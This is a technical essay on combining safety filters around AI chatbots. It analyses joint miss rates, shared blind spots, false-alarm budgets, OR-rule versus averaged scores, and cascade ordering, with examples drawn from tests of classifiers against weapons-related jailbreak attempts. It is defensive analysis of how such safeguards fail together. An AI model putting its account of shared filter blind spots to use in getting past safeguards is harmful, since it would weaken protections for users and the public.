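The variance at x is θ(x)(1 − θ(x)), and the covariance of two filters is k(x). Both terms follow the definitions for squared loss rather than Domingos's definitions for 0/1 loss.

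The table gives the terms at a single input for two filters that come from the same process and train on independent samples.

| θ(x) of both filters | Squared bias | Variance of each filter | Training covariance | Expected squared error of the averaged verdict | Probability that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.055 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
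| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row shows a blind spot, an input that both filters miss in every round. Their verdicts on it do not vary, so their covariance is zero and all of the error is squared bias. A developer might retrain the two filters a hundred times, find a training covariance of zero on this input, and wrongly conclude that they share no mistakes.

In every row, the probability that both filters miss equals the squared bias. For filters from different processes or with shared data, the probability is

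P(both miss x) = bias₁ × bias₂ + training covariance

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the expected joint miss rate of two filters is their squared bias averaged over harmful inputs, again with no variance term. If the filters share a blind spot covering 10% of harmful inputs and catch everything else, the average squared bias is 10%. Measured across inputs, that 10% is the sum of 1% from the product of the miss rates and 9% from the difficulty covariance, as in the bottom row of the encoded-request table. The blind spot accounts for almost all of the covariance across inputs but adds nothing to Ueda and Nakano's covariance.

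Bias does less harm under the OR-rule than in an average, as long as θ(x) is below 1. As the number of independently built filters grows, the squared error of their averaged verdict on an input falls toward θ(x)² but never below it. For θ(x) = 0.5, the average's squared error stays at or above 0.25, while the probability that ten filters all miss the input is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. If θ(x) = 1, adding filters does not help under either rule.

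### Sharing or splitting the training data

The obvious way to remove training covariance is to give each filter its own data. Salako and Strigini prove that this can't make a pair from the same process worse on average, as long as each filter's own miss probabilities stay the same. To see why, let θₛ(x) be the probability that a filter trained on the shared sample s misses x. Given s, the two filters miss independently, so both miss with probability θₛ(x)². Averaging over possible samples gives

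P(both miss x) = θ(x)² + variance of θₛ(x) over samples

The training covariance k(x) is this variance, so it cannot be negative. It is zero if every training sample produces the same miss probability. At the other extreme, if the training sample is the only source of randomness, running the same process twice on the same data produces the same filter, so the joint miss rate is p and the second filter is useless.

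For filters from different processes, the covariance k(x) can be negative, and sharing an influence may then be better. Salako and Strigini expect a positive covariance when the influence helps or harms both developments alike, as a changed deadline would. Label quality in a shared dataset is probably such an influence, since bad labels should harm almost any filter.

The theorem compares one shared sample with two separate samples, each as large as the shared one. It doesn't cover a developer who cuts a single dataset in half, because each filter then learns from fewer examples. This may raise each filter's θ(x) on many inputs, which would raise both the product of the miss rates and the average squared bias. The filters may also not be independent, because near-copies of one example can end up in both halves, the same annotators may have made the same mistakes throughout, and both filters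 may start from the same pretrained model.

Meir's *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators* analyzes this trade-off for averages of linear predictors. Training on disjoint subsets eliminates the covariance, but it never lowers the bias and often raises it. Splitting did better than training a single predictor on all the data when data were scarce and noisy, and the best number of subsets grew with the noise. For K subsets, the single predictor always did better once the dataset had more than K examples for each input variable. Krogh and Vedelsby's held-out examples involved a similar trade-off. Neither result gives the break-even point for a filter stack, because splitting improves an average partly by lowering its variance, which does not appear in the joint miss rate.

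*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) is a closer precedent. It compares two programs that developers debug with the same test cases to two programs that each have their own test cases. For programs from the same population, sharing a test suite adds a term to the expected joint failure rate. The term is the variance in the benefit of testing from suite to suite, averaged over inputs. At any one input, this variance can be as high as 0.25.

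In Popov and Littlewood's analysis, if running tests costs little, a developer with two test suites can run both programs on both suites instead of giving each program its own. Their model assumes that debugging never introduces new faults, so the extra tests can only improve each program and the pair, even though the programs become more alike. This is a reason to train both filters on all the data, but the guarantee does not carry over, because a filter trained on more data can start to miss inputs that it used to catch. Either shared or separate training data may therefore work better.

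Under the three-term formula, splitting lowers the expected joint miss rate of two filters from the same process if it raises the average of θ² by less than the training covariance it removes. The numbers below are invented.

| Training data | Miss rate of each filter | Product of miss rates | Difficulty covariance | Average training covariance | Expected joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
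| Shared | 8% | 0.64% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 2.84% |
| Split, small loss of accuracy | 10% | 1.00% | 1.6% | 0 | 2.60% |
| Split, larger loss of accuracy | 12% | 1.44% | 2.0% | 0 | 3.44% |

With shared data, the average of θ² is 0.64% + 1.2% = 1.84%. Splitting the data removes a training covariance of 1 percentage point, so it helps only if the average of θ² rises by less than that. The split pair is slightly better if the average rises to 2.60%, an increase of 0.76 points, and clearly worse if it rises to 3.44%, an increase of 1.6 points. If the difficulty covariance rises linearly between these two cases, the two pairs break even when each filter's miss rate is about 10.6%.

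Over many rounds, the correlation between the filters' misses (φ) is 0.30 with shared data, 0.18 after the split with a small loss, and 0.19 after the split with a larger loss. Both splits make the misses much less correlated, but only the split with the small loss makes the stack safer. Choosing the larger-loss pair over the shared-data pair because its misses are less correlated would therefore be a mistake.

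The joint miss rate also depends on which inputs the extra misses fall on. Suppose splitting the training data raises each filter's miss rate from 8% to 10%. If θ(x) rises by two percentage points on every input, the difficulty covariance stays at 1.2% and the joint miss rate is 2.20%. If θ(x) instead rises by a quarter of its value on every input, most of the increase falls on inputs that were already hard. The average of θ² then grows by a factor of 1.25², and the joint miss rate is about 2.88%, slightly worse than with shared data. Less training data therefore harms a stack most when it makes hard inputs harder, which seems likely for rare kinds of attack that have only a few examples in the full dataset.

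A developer can share some training data between the filters and keep the rest separate. When someone discovers a new kind of attack, training both filters on examples of it makes them more alike, but it also lowers θ(x) for both on those inputs. In the encoded-request example, doing this in every round would bring the joint miss rate to zero. Boeing faced a related choice with its 777 and decided against separately written software versions, because isolating the teams would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps prevent errors in the requirements. Salako and Strigini reply that developers do not have to choose between complete isolation and no diversity, since some communication may lower each program's failure rate by more than enough to offset the added similarity.

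How a developer finds new training examples also affects shared misses. Software testers often run two programs side by side and investigate only the cases where their outputs differ. Popov and Littlewood show that if programs that fail together always give the same wrong output, this method improves each program but not the pair. Two filters that miss the same input meet this condition, because both pass it. A developer who retrains filters only on their disagreements may therefore lower both miss rates without lowering the joint miss rate. Retraining could still reduce joint misses if the improvements generalize to other inputs, but the developer could not tell by comparing the two filters' verdicts.

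## Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A developer can always lower a stack's joint miss rate by making its filters flag more inputs. A filter that flags everything misses no harmful inputs, but it blocks every harmless one. The identities for the joint miss rate don't account for these false alarms because they cover only harmful inputs. The false alarm rate depends on the filters' thresholds.

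### The highest score decides

Suppose each of two filters flags an input when its score is 0.5 or more. At least one filter flags the input exactly when the higher score is 0.5 or more. When filters share a threshold, the OR-rule therefore applies that threshold to the highest score. If the thresholds differ, we can subtract each filter's threshold from its score, and the stack blocks the input when the largest difference is zero or more.

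An averaged ensemble applies its threshold to the mean score instead. To compare the two for a pair of filters, let m be the mean of their scores, d the distance between the scores, and t the target, which is 1 for a harmful input and 0 for a harmless one. The squared error of the mean score is (m − t)². Each score is d/2 from the mean, so the ambiguity is d²/4 and the filters' average squared error is (m − t)² + d²/4. The highest score is m + d/2, and its squared error is

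(m + d/2 − t)² = (m − t)² + d²/4 + d(m − t)

Suppose two filters each score an input from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and the stack uses the higher score. The stack's squared error equals the filters' average squared error plus d(m − t), where d is the gap between the two scores, m is their mean, and t is 1 for a harmful input and 0 for a harmless one. On a harmful input, the extra term is −d(1 − m), so disagreement brings the stack's error below the filters' average. On a harmless input, the term is +dm, so disagreement raises the stack's error above that average. For example, if the scores are 0.9 and 0.3, the stack's squared error on a harmful input is 0.01, compared with an average of 0.25 for the filters. On a harmless input, it is 0.81, compared with an average of 0.45.

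| Input | Average of the two filters | Mean score (0.6) | Highest score (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Harmless | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

As before, averaging gains 0.09 whatever the label. Taking the highest score gains 0.24 if the input is harmful but loses 0.36 if it is harmless.

Published results on combining classifiers by their highest output can look more favourable than this. In *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*, Tumer and Ghosh treat each classifier's output for a class as the true probability of that class plus random noise. The noise moves the boundary between classes away from its best position, which adds errors to those that even a perfect classifier would make. Averaging N classifiers with independent noise divides this added error by N. If their noise has an average correlation of δ, the added error is (1 + δ(N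 − 1))/N times that of a single classifier, which gives variance and covariance the same weights as Ueda and Nakano's formula. For independent, normally distributed noise, taking the highest output reduces the added error to 68% of a single classifier's with two classifiers and 34% with ten, compared with 50% and 10% for averaging.

Tumer and Ghosh take the highest output for each class and then compare the classes. The highest of several noisy numbers tends to be too high, but this upward shift is the same for each class, so it cancels in the comparison. It doesn't cancel under the OR-rule, which compares the highest "harmful" score with a fixed threshold. With independent normal noise, the shift is 0.56 standard deviations for two filters and 1.54 for ten.

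Tumer and Ghosh's rule and the OR-rule can disagree when two filters each score "harmless" as one minus their score for "harmful". If their harmful scores are 0.6 and 0.1, the highest harmless score is 0.9 and the highest harmful score is 0.6, so Tumer and Ghosh's rule passes the input. The OR-rule with a threshold of 0.5 blocks it because one harmful score is above the threshold. For two such filters, Tumer and Ghosh's rule always gives the same verdict as averaging the harmful scores and applying a threshold of 0.5.

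### Good and bad disagreement

For verdicts, the same dependence on the label appears in a decomposition by Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*. They define disagreement on an input as the share of members whose verdict differs from the ensemble's. If the ensemble is right, the members that disagree with it are the ones that are wrong, so

ensemble error = 0 = average error − disagreement

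If the ensemble is wrong, the members that disagree with it are the ones that are right. Their share is one minus the average error, so

ensemble error = 1 = average error + disagreement

Averaging over all inputs gives

ensemble error rate = average error rate − good disagreement + bad disagreement

Disagreement is called good on inputs where the ensemble is right and bad where it is wrong. Each kind is averaged over all inputs, and an input where it does not occur counts as zero.

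Brown and Kuncheva derived this for majority votes between two classes. Didaci, Fumera and Roli (2013), in *Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, pointed out that it holds for any combining rule and extended it to more than two classes. The two steps above do not depend on how the ensemble combines its members' outputs, so they also apply to the OR-rule.

A stack under the OR-rule blocks every input on which its filters disagree, so disagreement is always good on harmful inputs and always bad on harmless ones. Under a majority vote, disagreement on harmful inputs can be either good or bad. For example, if only one of three filters flags a harmful input, the majority vote passes it, and the disagreement is bad.

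Brown and Kuncheva illustrate the range of outcomes with three classifiers that are each right on 60% of inputs. The first two columns of the table give their example, and the other two show the results of the OR-rule on the same patterns.

| Pattern of right verdicts | Error of majority vote | OR-rule, if all inputs are harmful | OR-rule, if all inputs are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly two right on 90% of inputs, none on 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
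| All three right on 40% of inputs, exactly one on 60% | 60% | 0% | 60% |

The top row is the best possible pattern for a majority vote. The bottom row is the worst, but it is ideal for catching harmful inputs under the OR-rule, because every input has at least one filter that flags it. Brown and Kuncheva call a vote "wasted" if it does not affect the outcome. Under the OR-rule, one flag is enough to catch a harmful input, so any others are wasted. A method that builds good ensembles for majority voting may therefore choose the wrong filters for a stack.

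Calculating the disagreement terms requires already knowing the ensemble's errors, as does calculating the diversity-effect of Wood and colleagues. Didaci and colleagues also derived a counterpart of the bias–variance–covariance decomposition for any combining rule, but could not yet interpret the term that replaces the covariance.

### The false-alarm identity

For two filters, the decomposition on harmful inputs is the identity for the joint miss rate, which subtracts half the disagreement rate from the average miss rate. The identity for harmless inputs has the opposite sign. Let u and v be 1 if filters A and B, respectively, flag a harmless input and 0 if they pass it. The stack raises a false alarm if either is 1, so its indicator is u + v − uv. Because u² = u and v² = v,

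u + v − uv = (u + v)/2 + (u − v)²/2

Averaging over harmless inputs gives

false alarm rate of the stack = average false alarm rate + ½ × disagreement rate on harmless inputs

Suppose two filters each flag 100 of 10,000 harmless inputs, and 40 of those inputs are flagged by both. The filters disagree on 60 + 60 = 120 inputs, or 1.2%. The stack's false alarm rate is the filters' average rate plus half their disagreement rate, or 1% + 0.6% = 1.6%, which matches a direct count of 100 + 100 − 40 = 160 inputs.

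If the filters' false alarm rates are f₁ and f₂, the covariance form is

false alarm rate of the stack = f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ − Cov(u, v)

For false alarms, a positive covariance reduces the error. A developer would like two filters to miss different harmful inputs but raise false alarms on the same harmless ones. A single correlation measured over all errors combines these opposite effects, so it can't predict whether a pair will work well.

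Medical researchers call the OR-rule "believe the positive". *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* explains that the accuracy of the combined test depends on how the two results are related among people with the disease and among people without it. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives the sum of the two tests' false positive rates as an upper bound on the combined rate. This bound is useful for setting thresholds because it holds whether or not the tests are independent.

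### When added disagreement pays

Whether more disagreement is worthwhile depends on how common harmful inputs are and how much each kind of error costs. Let h be the share of inputs that are harmful, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Write D₁ for the disagreement rate on harmful inputs and D₀ for the rate on harmless ones. The expected cost per input is

hM × (average miss rate − ½D₁) + (1 − h)F × (average false alarm rate + ½D₀)

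If a change to the filters leaves their average error rates as they were, it lowers the expected cost when

hM × (increase in D₁) > (1 − h)F × (increase in D₀)

For example, suppose one input in 1,000 is harmful, and retraining raises disagreement by 5 percentage points on harmful inputs and by 0.5 points on harmless ones. In a million inputs, the stack then catches 25 more harmful ones but raises about 2,500 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Because most inputs are harmless, a small rise in disagreement on them can outweigh a much larger rise on harmful inputs.

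There is a simpler condition for adding filter B to a stack that so far consists only of filter A. The new stack differs from the old one only on inputs that B flags and A passes. Adding B therefore pays if

M × (harmful inputs that only B flags) > F × (harmless inputs that only B flags)

Reviewers can check this by labelling only the inputs that B flags and A passes, since B makes no difference to the rest.

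*Combining Multiple Biometrics* gives an example in which adding a second test increases the total number of errors. In biometrics, accepting a person's claimed identity corresponds to flagging, so a false accept corresponds to a false alarm and a false reject to a miss. The stronger of two tests makes 200 errors alone, 100 of each kind. Under the OR-rule, combining it with a test that has ten times its error rates produces 1,099 false accepts and 1 false reject. The total is then 1,100, so the stronger test is better alone if all errors are equally bad. But the weaker test also prevents 99 of the 100 false rejects while adding 999 false accepts. By the condition above, adding it is worthwhile if a false reject is more than about ten times as bad as a false accept. Companies that guard against help with weapons may well consider a miss that much worse than a false alarm, but they still limit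 how many harmless requests they refuse.

### Two filters on one budget

Operators often set a limit on false alarms and choose thresholds that keep the system within it. If one filter already reaches the limit, operators can add a second only by making both flag less, so each misses more harmful content. Comparing a stack with a single filter at unchanged thresholds hides these extra misses.

Suppose each filter's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a mean of 0 on harmless inputs and 3.61 on harmful inputs. A single filter with a threshold of 2.33 then has a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%.

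Two such filters with independent false alarms have to share the 1% budget. Solving 1 − (1 − f)² = 0.01 gives each filter a false alarm rate f of 0.501%, and its threshold rises to 2.57. On harmful inputs, the new threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations below the mean instead of 1.28, so each filter's miss rate rises from 10% to 15.1%. The joint miss rate now depends on φ:

| Miss correlation φ | Joint miss rate of two filters | Miss rate of one filter with the same budget |
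|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 6.1% | 10% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15.1% | 10% |

At unchanged thresholds, a second filter of equal quality could not worsen the joint miss rate, and it helped at any φ below 1. With a fixed limit on false alarms, it helps only if φ is below about 0.60, and above that one filter is better. The break-even point depends on the shape of the score distributions, but 0.60 is within the range of 0.30 to 0.75 that Yang reports from an earlier study. An operator who measures only φ could therefore add a filter that makes the system less safe.

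The thresholds also depend on how much the filters' false alarms overlap. If both filters flag exactly the same harmless inputs, each can keep its original threshold and its 1% false alarm rate. With φ = 0.3, the joint miss rate is then 3.7% instead of 6.1%. An operator who doesn't know the overlap can set each filter's false alarm rate to 0.5%, because the stack's rate can't exceed the sum of the two. Assuming independence would allow 0.501% each, which is nearly the same. Larger stacks need stricter thresholds. Ten filters with independent false alarms would get about 0.1% each, and each would miss 30% of harmful inputs.

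The filters need not get equal shares of the allowed false alarms. *Hybrid Fusion for Biometrics Combining Score level and Decision level Fusion* warns that the OR-rule can degrade performance when one classifier is much weaker than the other. It also describes a method that sets both thresholds together to minimise misses at a given false accept rate, and reports that this always improves on the single classifiers. On the data used to set the thresholds, such a method should do no worse than the stronger filter alone, because it can raise the weaker filter's threshold until that filter never flags anything.

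### Why score correlation does not determine shared misses

Changing the thresholds also changes φ, even if the filters and their scores stay the same. Suppose the scores of two filters on harmful inputs are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. Each filter misses the inputs with the lowest scores, so the joint miss rate depends on how often both scores are very low. If h is the number of standard deviations between the threshold and the mean, the joint miss rate is

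p² + (1/2π) × the integral of exp(−h²/(1 + sin z)) from z = 0 to z = π/6

The upper limit is the angle whose sine is 0.5. For p = 10%, h is 1.28, the second term is 2.24% and the joint miss rate is 3.24%. For p = 1%, h is 2.33, the second term is 0.119% and the joint miss rate is 0.129%.

The result also depends on the shape of the joint distribution. Suppose two filters give identical scores on a random half of harmful inputs and independent scores on the other half. Each filter's scores still have the same normal distribution, and their correlation is still 0.5. But the joint miss rate is ½p + ½p², so φ is 0.5 at every threshold.

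| Scores on harmful inputs, correlation 0.5 | Miss rate of each filter | Joint miss rate | Multiple of the independent rate | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly normal | 10% | 3.2% | 3 | 0.25 |
| Jointly normal | 1% | 0.13% | 13 | 0.12 |
| Identical on half of inputs | 10% | 5.5% | 5.5 | 0.50 |
| Identical on half of inputs | 1% | 0.505% | 50 | 0.50 |

In the jointly normal case, as each filter's miss rate falls from 10% to 1%, φ halves, but the joint miss rate goes from 3 times to 13 times the product of the two miss rates. φ and this ratio measure different things, so a lower φ does not by itself show that the filters are more independent. The second filter catches 68% of the first one's misses at the 10% miss rate and 87% at the 1% miss rate, whereas independent filters would catch 90% and 99%.

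Under a normal distribution, extreme scores in two filters coincide less and less often as the threshold moves outwards. Real filters may behave more like the second pair if some attacks lower both scores together. The correlation over all harmful inputs mostly reflects ordinary scores, so it can't be used to tell the two cases apart. An operator who changes a threshold therefore needs to count joint misses again at the new setting. For the same reason, the accuracy of Chen's conversion between φ and the correlation of underlying scores depends on how well the normal model fits.

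### When a combined score beats the OR-rule

Once false alarms have a budget, the natural question is which rule catches the most harmful inputs within it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, answers this. For any evidence about an input, such as its scores or the filters' verdicts, calculate the likelihood ratio

probability of this evidence if the input is harmful / probability of this evidence if it is harmless

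The best rule blocks the inputs with the highest ratios until it has used up the budget.

Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar (2007), in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, apply the lemma to verdicts. Two filters produce four patterns of verdicts, and the optimal rule blocks patterns in order of likelihood ratio, highest first. The OR-rule blocks every pattern except "both pass", so it is optimal for its own false alarm rate if that pattern has the lowest ratio. Barreno and colleagues prove that "both pass" always has the lowest ratio if the filters' verdicts are independent among harmful inputs and among harmless inputs, and each filter flags a larger share of harmful inputs than of harmless ones.

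Without independence, the OR-rule can fail this test. In one of Barreno and colleagues' examples, 10% of harmful inputs and 30% of harmless inputs are flagged only by filter B, while 20% of harmful inputs and 50% of harmless ones get past both filters. The likelihood ratios are 0.33 and 0.40, so a lone flag from B is weaker evidence of harm than no flag at all. The OR-rule catches 80% of harmful inputs at a false alarm rate of 50%. Blocking everything A flags, plus a random 60% of the inputs that neither flags, would catch 82% at the same rate. Random blocking is impractical for a safety system, but the example shows why B's overall accuracy does not justify giving it a veto.

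The optimal rule for verdicts requires an estimate of the probability of every pattern of verdicts, and n filters have 2ⁿ patterns. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* expresses the rule in terms of correlations of all orders, so pairwise measurements are not enough here either.

Scores carry more information than verdicts, because a filter that just fails to flag an input gives different evidence from one that finds nothing suspicious. In the normal example, a score s has a likelihood ratio of exp(μs − μ²/2), where μ = 3.61 is the mean score of harmful inputs. If the two filters' scores are independent within each class, their ratios multiply:

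exp(μs₁ − μ²/2) × exp(μs₂ − μ²/2) = exp(μ(s₁ + s₂) − μ²)

This depends only on the sum of the scores, so a threshold on their average is the best possible rule. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017) gives the same result for combining statistical tests. The average is still optimal if the scores are jointly normal with the same correlation in both classes.

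The advantage disappears if each harmful input affects only one filter's score. For example, one filter may detect encoded text and another may detect chemical names. If either filter is equally likely to be the one affected, the likelihood ratio is

½exp(μs₁ − μ²/2) + ½exp(μs₂ − μ²/2)

The larger exponential dominates this sum unless the scores are close, so the best rule is nearly the OR-rule, which puts a threshold on the highest score. The table compares the two rules for the same normal distributions, with a false alarm budget of 1% in every row.

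| Which scores a harmful input raises | Miss rate with the OR-rule | Miss rate with the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Both, independent scores | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Both, correlation 0.5 in each class | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| Only one, independent scores | 15% | 41% |

In the bottom row, averaging weakens the evidence because the second filter adds only noise. In the top row, the OR-rule discards evidence because it passes an input when both scores are slightly below the threshold, even though two such scores can together be strong evidence of harm.

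Statisticians have found the same pattern for p-values. A filter's p-value is the probability that a harmless input would receive at least as high a score. The OR-rule with equal false alarm rates blocks an input when its smallest p-value is below a limit. *TFisher Tests* (2018) describes the smallest p-value as optimal when very few tests carry a signal, and a sum of logarithms of p-values as optimal when all of them do. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy are more sceptical of the smallest p-value. They prove it exactly optimal in a setting with an odd dependence between the tests, and find the method "very difficult to justify in practice". The two views are compatible, because a rule can be nearly optimal for specialised filters without being exactly optimal in any natural case.

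Tests in biometrics favour combining scores. *Studies of Biometric Fusion*, from NIST, the US standards institute, found that the most effective methods were logistic regression, which learns a weighted sum of scores, and multiplying likelihood ratios. At a fixed false accept rate of 0.01%, combining a face with one fingerprint reduced false rejects by 64–85%, while combining different algorithms that read the same data reduced them by only 8–33%. Filters that all read the same prompt resemble the second case, so their gains may be modest too. *Likelihood Ratio Based Biometric Score Fusion* (2008) also reports consistently high performance for a likelihood-ratio method that allows for correlated scores.

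Cunningham and colleagues tested averaging for safety filters on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to obtain information about weapons. They set every classifier and every combination to refuse 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations. They averaged the classifiers' logits, the logarithms of the odds that each classifier assigns to harm. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, its logit equals the logarithm of its likelihood ratio plus a constant, so adding logits is the optimal rule when scores are independent within each class.

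Averaging the linear probe with a small language-model classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than using either alone. Averaging two language-model classifiers helped only modestly, and their scores were more strongly correlated. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the test data, which probably makes the averages look slightly better than they are, although equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the small classifier. They did not report how the same pairs would perform under the OR-rule, so the experiment supports averaging two filters rather than using one, but does not show whether averaging is better than the OR-rule.

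Another of their comparisons suggests that combining evidence earlier can help. An older system had separate classifiers for prompts and answers, either of which could block. A newer one used a single classifier that read each answer together with its prompt. Both systems refused 0.1% of the ordinary conversations. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older system and 2 in 226,000 on the newer one, about half the rate. With so few vulnerabilities, the difference could easily be chance, and the newer system also used a larger model to check answers. But reading the prompt and answer together could plausibly help. If an answer calls chemicals "food flavorings", a classifier that sees only the answer may find nothing wrong, and no rule for combining verdicts can restore the context it lacked.

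A combined score requires filters that report scores on comparable scales and labelled examples of both classes to set the weights, while the OR-rule requires neither. A filter bought from another company may return only a verdict. Where scores are available, an operator can average those from filters that detect the same kind of harm, apply the OR-rule between groups that detect different kinds, and give each group a share of the false-alarm budget.

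## Cascades: conditional misses, order and escalation

A veto cascade blocks the same inputs as running all its filters at once under the OR-rule, so the identities for the joint miss rate still apply. But each later filter receives only the inputs that the earlier ones passed. Its results in deployment therefore cover only those inputs, and the operator needs a formula for its misses on them.

### The chain rule

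Of the harmful inputs that filter 1 misses, let P(2 misses | 1 missed) be the share that filter 2 also misses. If filter 1 misses 100 of 1,000 harmful inputs and filter 2 misses 40 of those 100, the joint miss rate is 0.10 × 0.40 = 4%. A third filter multiplies this by its own miss rate on the remaining 40, and so on:

joint miss rate = p₁ × P(2 misses | 1 missed) × P(3 misses | 1 and 2 missed) × …

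The chain rule does not require independence. The multiplication argument replaces each conditional miss rate with the filter's miss rate on all harmful inputs, which is usually lower.

### Order, cost and apparent strength

Suppose filter A misses 100 of 1,000 harmful inputs, filter B misses 50, and 40 escape both.

| Order | Miss rate of the first stage | Miss rate of the second stage on what reaches it | Joint miss rate |
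|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| B, then A | 5% | 80% | 4% |

The order of the filters does not affect the joint miss rate, because the same 40 inputs escape both filters either way, but it does affect how good each filter looks. A misses 10% when it runs first and 80% when it runs second, yet removing it raises the stack's miss rate from 4% to 5% in either order. Medical researchers face a similar problem when only some patients take a second test. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, warn that accuracy estimates from such studies are generally biased unless the analysis accounts for this selection.

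Order also affects cost. Let c be the cost of running a filter once and q the share of all traffic it flags. Running A first costs c_A + (1 − q_A)c_B per input, and running B first costs c_B + (1 − q_B)c_A. Subtracting one from the other shows that A should go first if

q_A / c_A > q_B / c_B

The filter with more flags per unit of compute therefore goes first. This usually saves little, because most traffic is harmless and passes every stage. For example, if A uses 1 unit of compute and flags 2% of traffic, while B uses 20 units and flags 1%, the average is 20.6 units with A first and 21.0 with B first. An input filter can save more by running before the chatbot, since the chatbot doesn't have to answer blocked prompts.

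### Stages that change the text

Order is irrelevant to the joint miss rate only if each filter reads the same input at every position in the sequence. Suppose 800 of 1,000 harmful prompts are in English and 200 in Chinese. Filter A misses 10% of the prompts in each language and translates everything it lets through into English for the next filter. Filter B misses 10% of English prompts and all Chinese ones. Within each language, the two filters miss independently. If A runs first, it misses 100 prompts, which reach B in English, and B misses 10 of them, a joint miss rate of 1%. If B runs first, it misses 80 English and 200 Chinese prompts, and A misses 28 of these 280, a joint miss rate of 2.8%.

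The chain rule still holds for each order, but B's conditional miss rate is now for translated text, so it can't be calculated from B's 28% miss rate on the original prompts. If a stage rewrites long prompts to shorten them, it may also remove the passage that the next filter would have recognised, and the joint miss rate can then exceed that filter's miss rate on the original text.

Stages that change the response cause the same difficulty. One safeguard tested by Alotaibi and Ahmed adds an instruction that encourages the model to refuse, so an output classifier behind it receives a different answer than it would have otherwise. From safeguards measured one at a time, Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated a false refusal rate of 60% for their stack, but the assembled stack's rate was 83%. Interactions between stages are one possible reason. To apply the chain rule to such a system, a tester has to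 run the whole sequence and record each filter's input.

### Training a later filter on earlier misses

The second filter's contribution depends on how it handles the first one's misses, so a developer can train it on those misses. The classic precedent is the 2001 face detector that Viola and Jones describe in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*. Its 38 stages examine about 50,000 regions of an image, at most a few dozen of which are faces. Each stage either discards a region or sends it on, and the detector reports a face only if all 38 stages accept the region. If we treat non-faces as the content to catch, this is a veto cascade, and a false detection is a joint miss.

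In their longer account of the detector, Viola and Jones use the chain rule to set targets. They calculate the false detection rate as a product of stage rates, each measured "on the examples that get through to it". Ten stages that each let through 30% of the non-faces reaching them have a joint false detection rate of 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million.

Viola and Jones compared a ten-stage cascade with a single large classifier. They trained the first stage on 5,000 faces and 10,000 random non-faces, and the second on the same faces plus 5,000 non-faces that the first had wrongly accepted. Each later stage learned from the mistakes of the stages before it. The single classifier, trained on all the examples used for the ten stages, was about as accurate, but the cascade was almost ten times faster. The experiment supports the cascade mainly as a way to save computation. That saving depended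 on most image regions being non-faces, which early stages could discard. In the full 38-stage detector, an average region went through fewer than two stages.

The method has another advantage when examples are plentiful. Viola and Jones note that the last stages can effectively search hundreds of millions of non-faces to find 10,000 that the earlier stages get wrong. They could collect non-faces automatically from pictures without faces. A developer of safety filters has no such supply, because someone has to identify the harmful inputs that a filter passed. If the first filter misses 10% of 1,000 labelled harmful examples, only 100 remain for training the second.

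A second filter trained only on harmful inputs that the first filter misses may do badly on those the first catches. This does not matter while both are running, but it makes the stack fragile if the developer later replaces or retrains the first filter. Keeping some ordinary harmful examples in the second filter's training data would reduce this risk.

### Negative correlation learning and a loss for joint misses

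Negative correlation learning takes a different approach, training all members of an averaged ensemble together. In the notation of the ambiguity decomposition, member i minimises

½(fᵢ − t)² + λ(fᵢ − F) × (the sum of fⱼ − F over the other members)

The first term is the member's own squared error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Deviations from the average F sum to zero, so the other members' deviations sum to −(fᵢ − F), and the penalty equals −λ(fᵢ − F)². A member therefore lowers its loss by moving away from the average.

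The method's inventors treated F as fixed when they calculated how the loss changes with fᵢ. Brown and Wyatt (2003), in *The Use of the Ambiguity Decomposition in Neural Network Ensemble Learning Methods*, dropped that assumption and showed that the method exploits the ambiguity decomposition. Brown and colleagues write the corresponding loss for the whole ensemble as

average of ½(fᵢ − t)² − κ × average of ½(fᵢ − F)²

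With κ = 0, each member trains separately. With κ = 1, the loss is half the ensemble's squared error, by the ambiguity decomposition. Intermediate values set how much weight training gives to the covariance. More weight is not always better, as *Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles* shows: λ = 1 amounts to training the ensemble as one large machine with no regularisation, which makes it prone to fitting noise.

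For a stack under the OR-rule, the corresponding loss follows from the definition of a joint miss. Treat each filter's score sᵢ as the probability that it flags the input, independently of the other filters. The stack then passes the input with probability

P = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ)

If a miss is K times as bad as a false alarm, the loss is K × P on a harmful input and 1 − P on a harmless one. Without the 1 − P term, the filters could minimize the loss by flagging every input.

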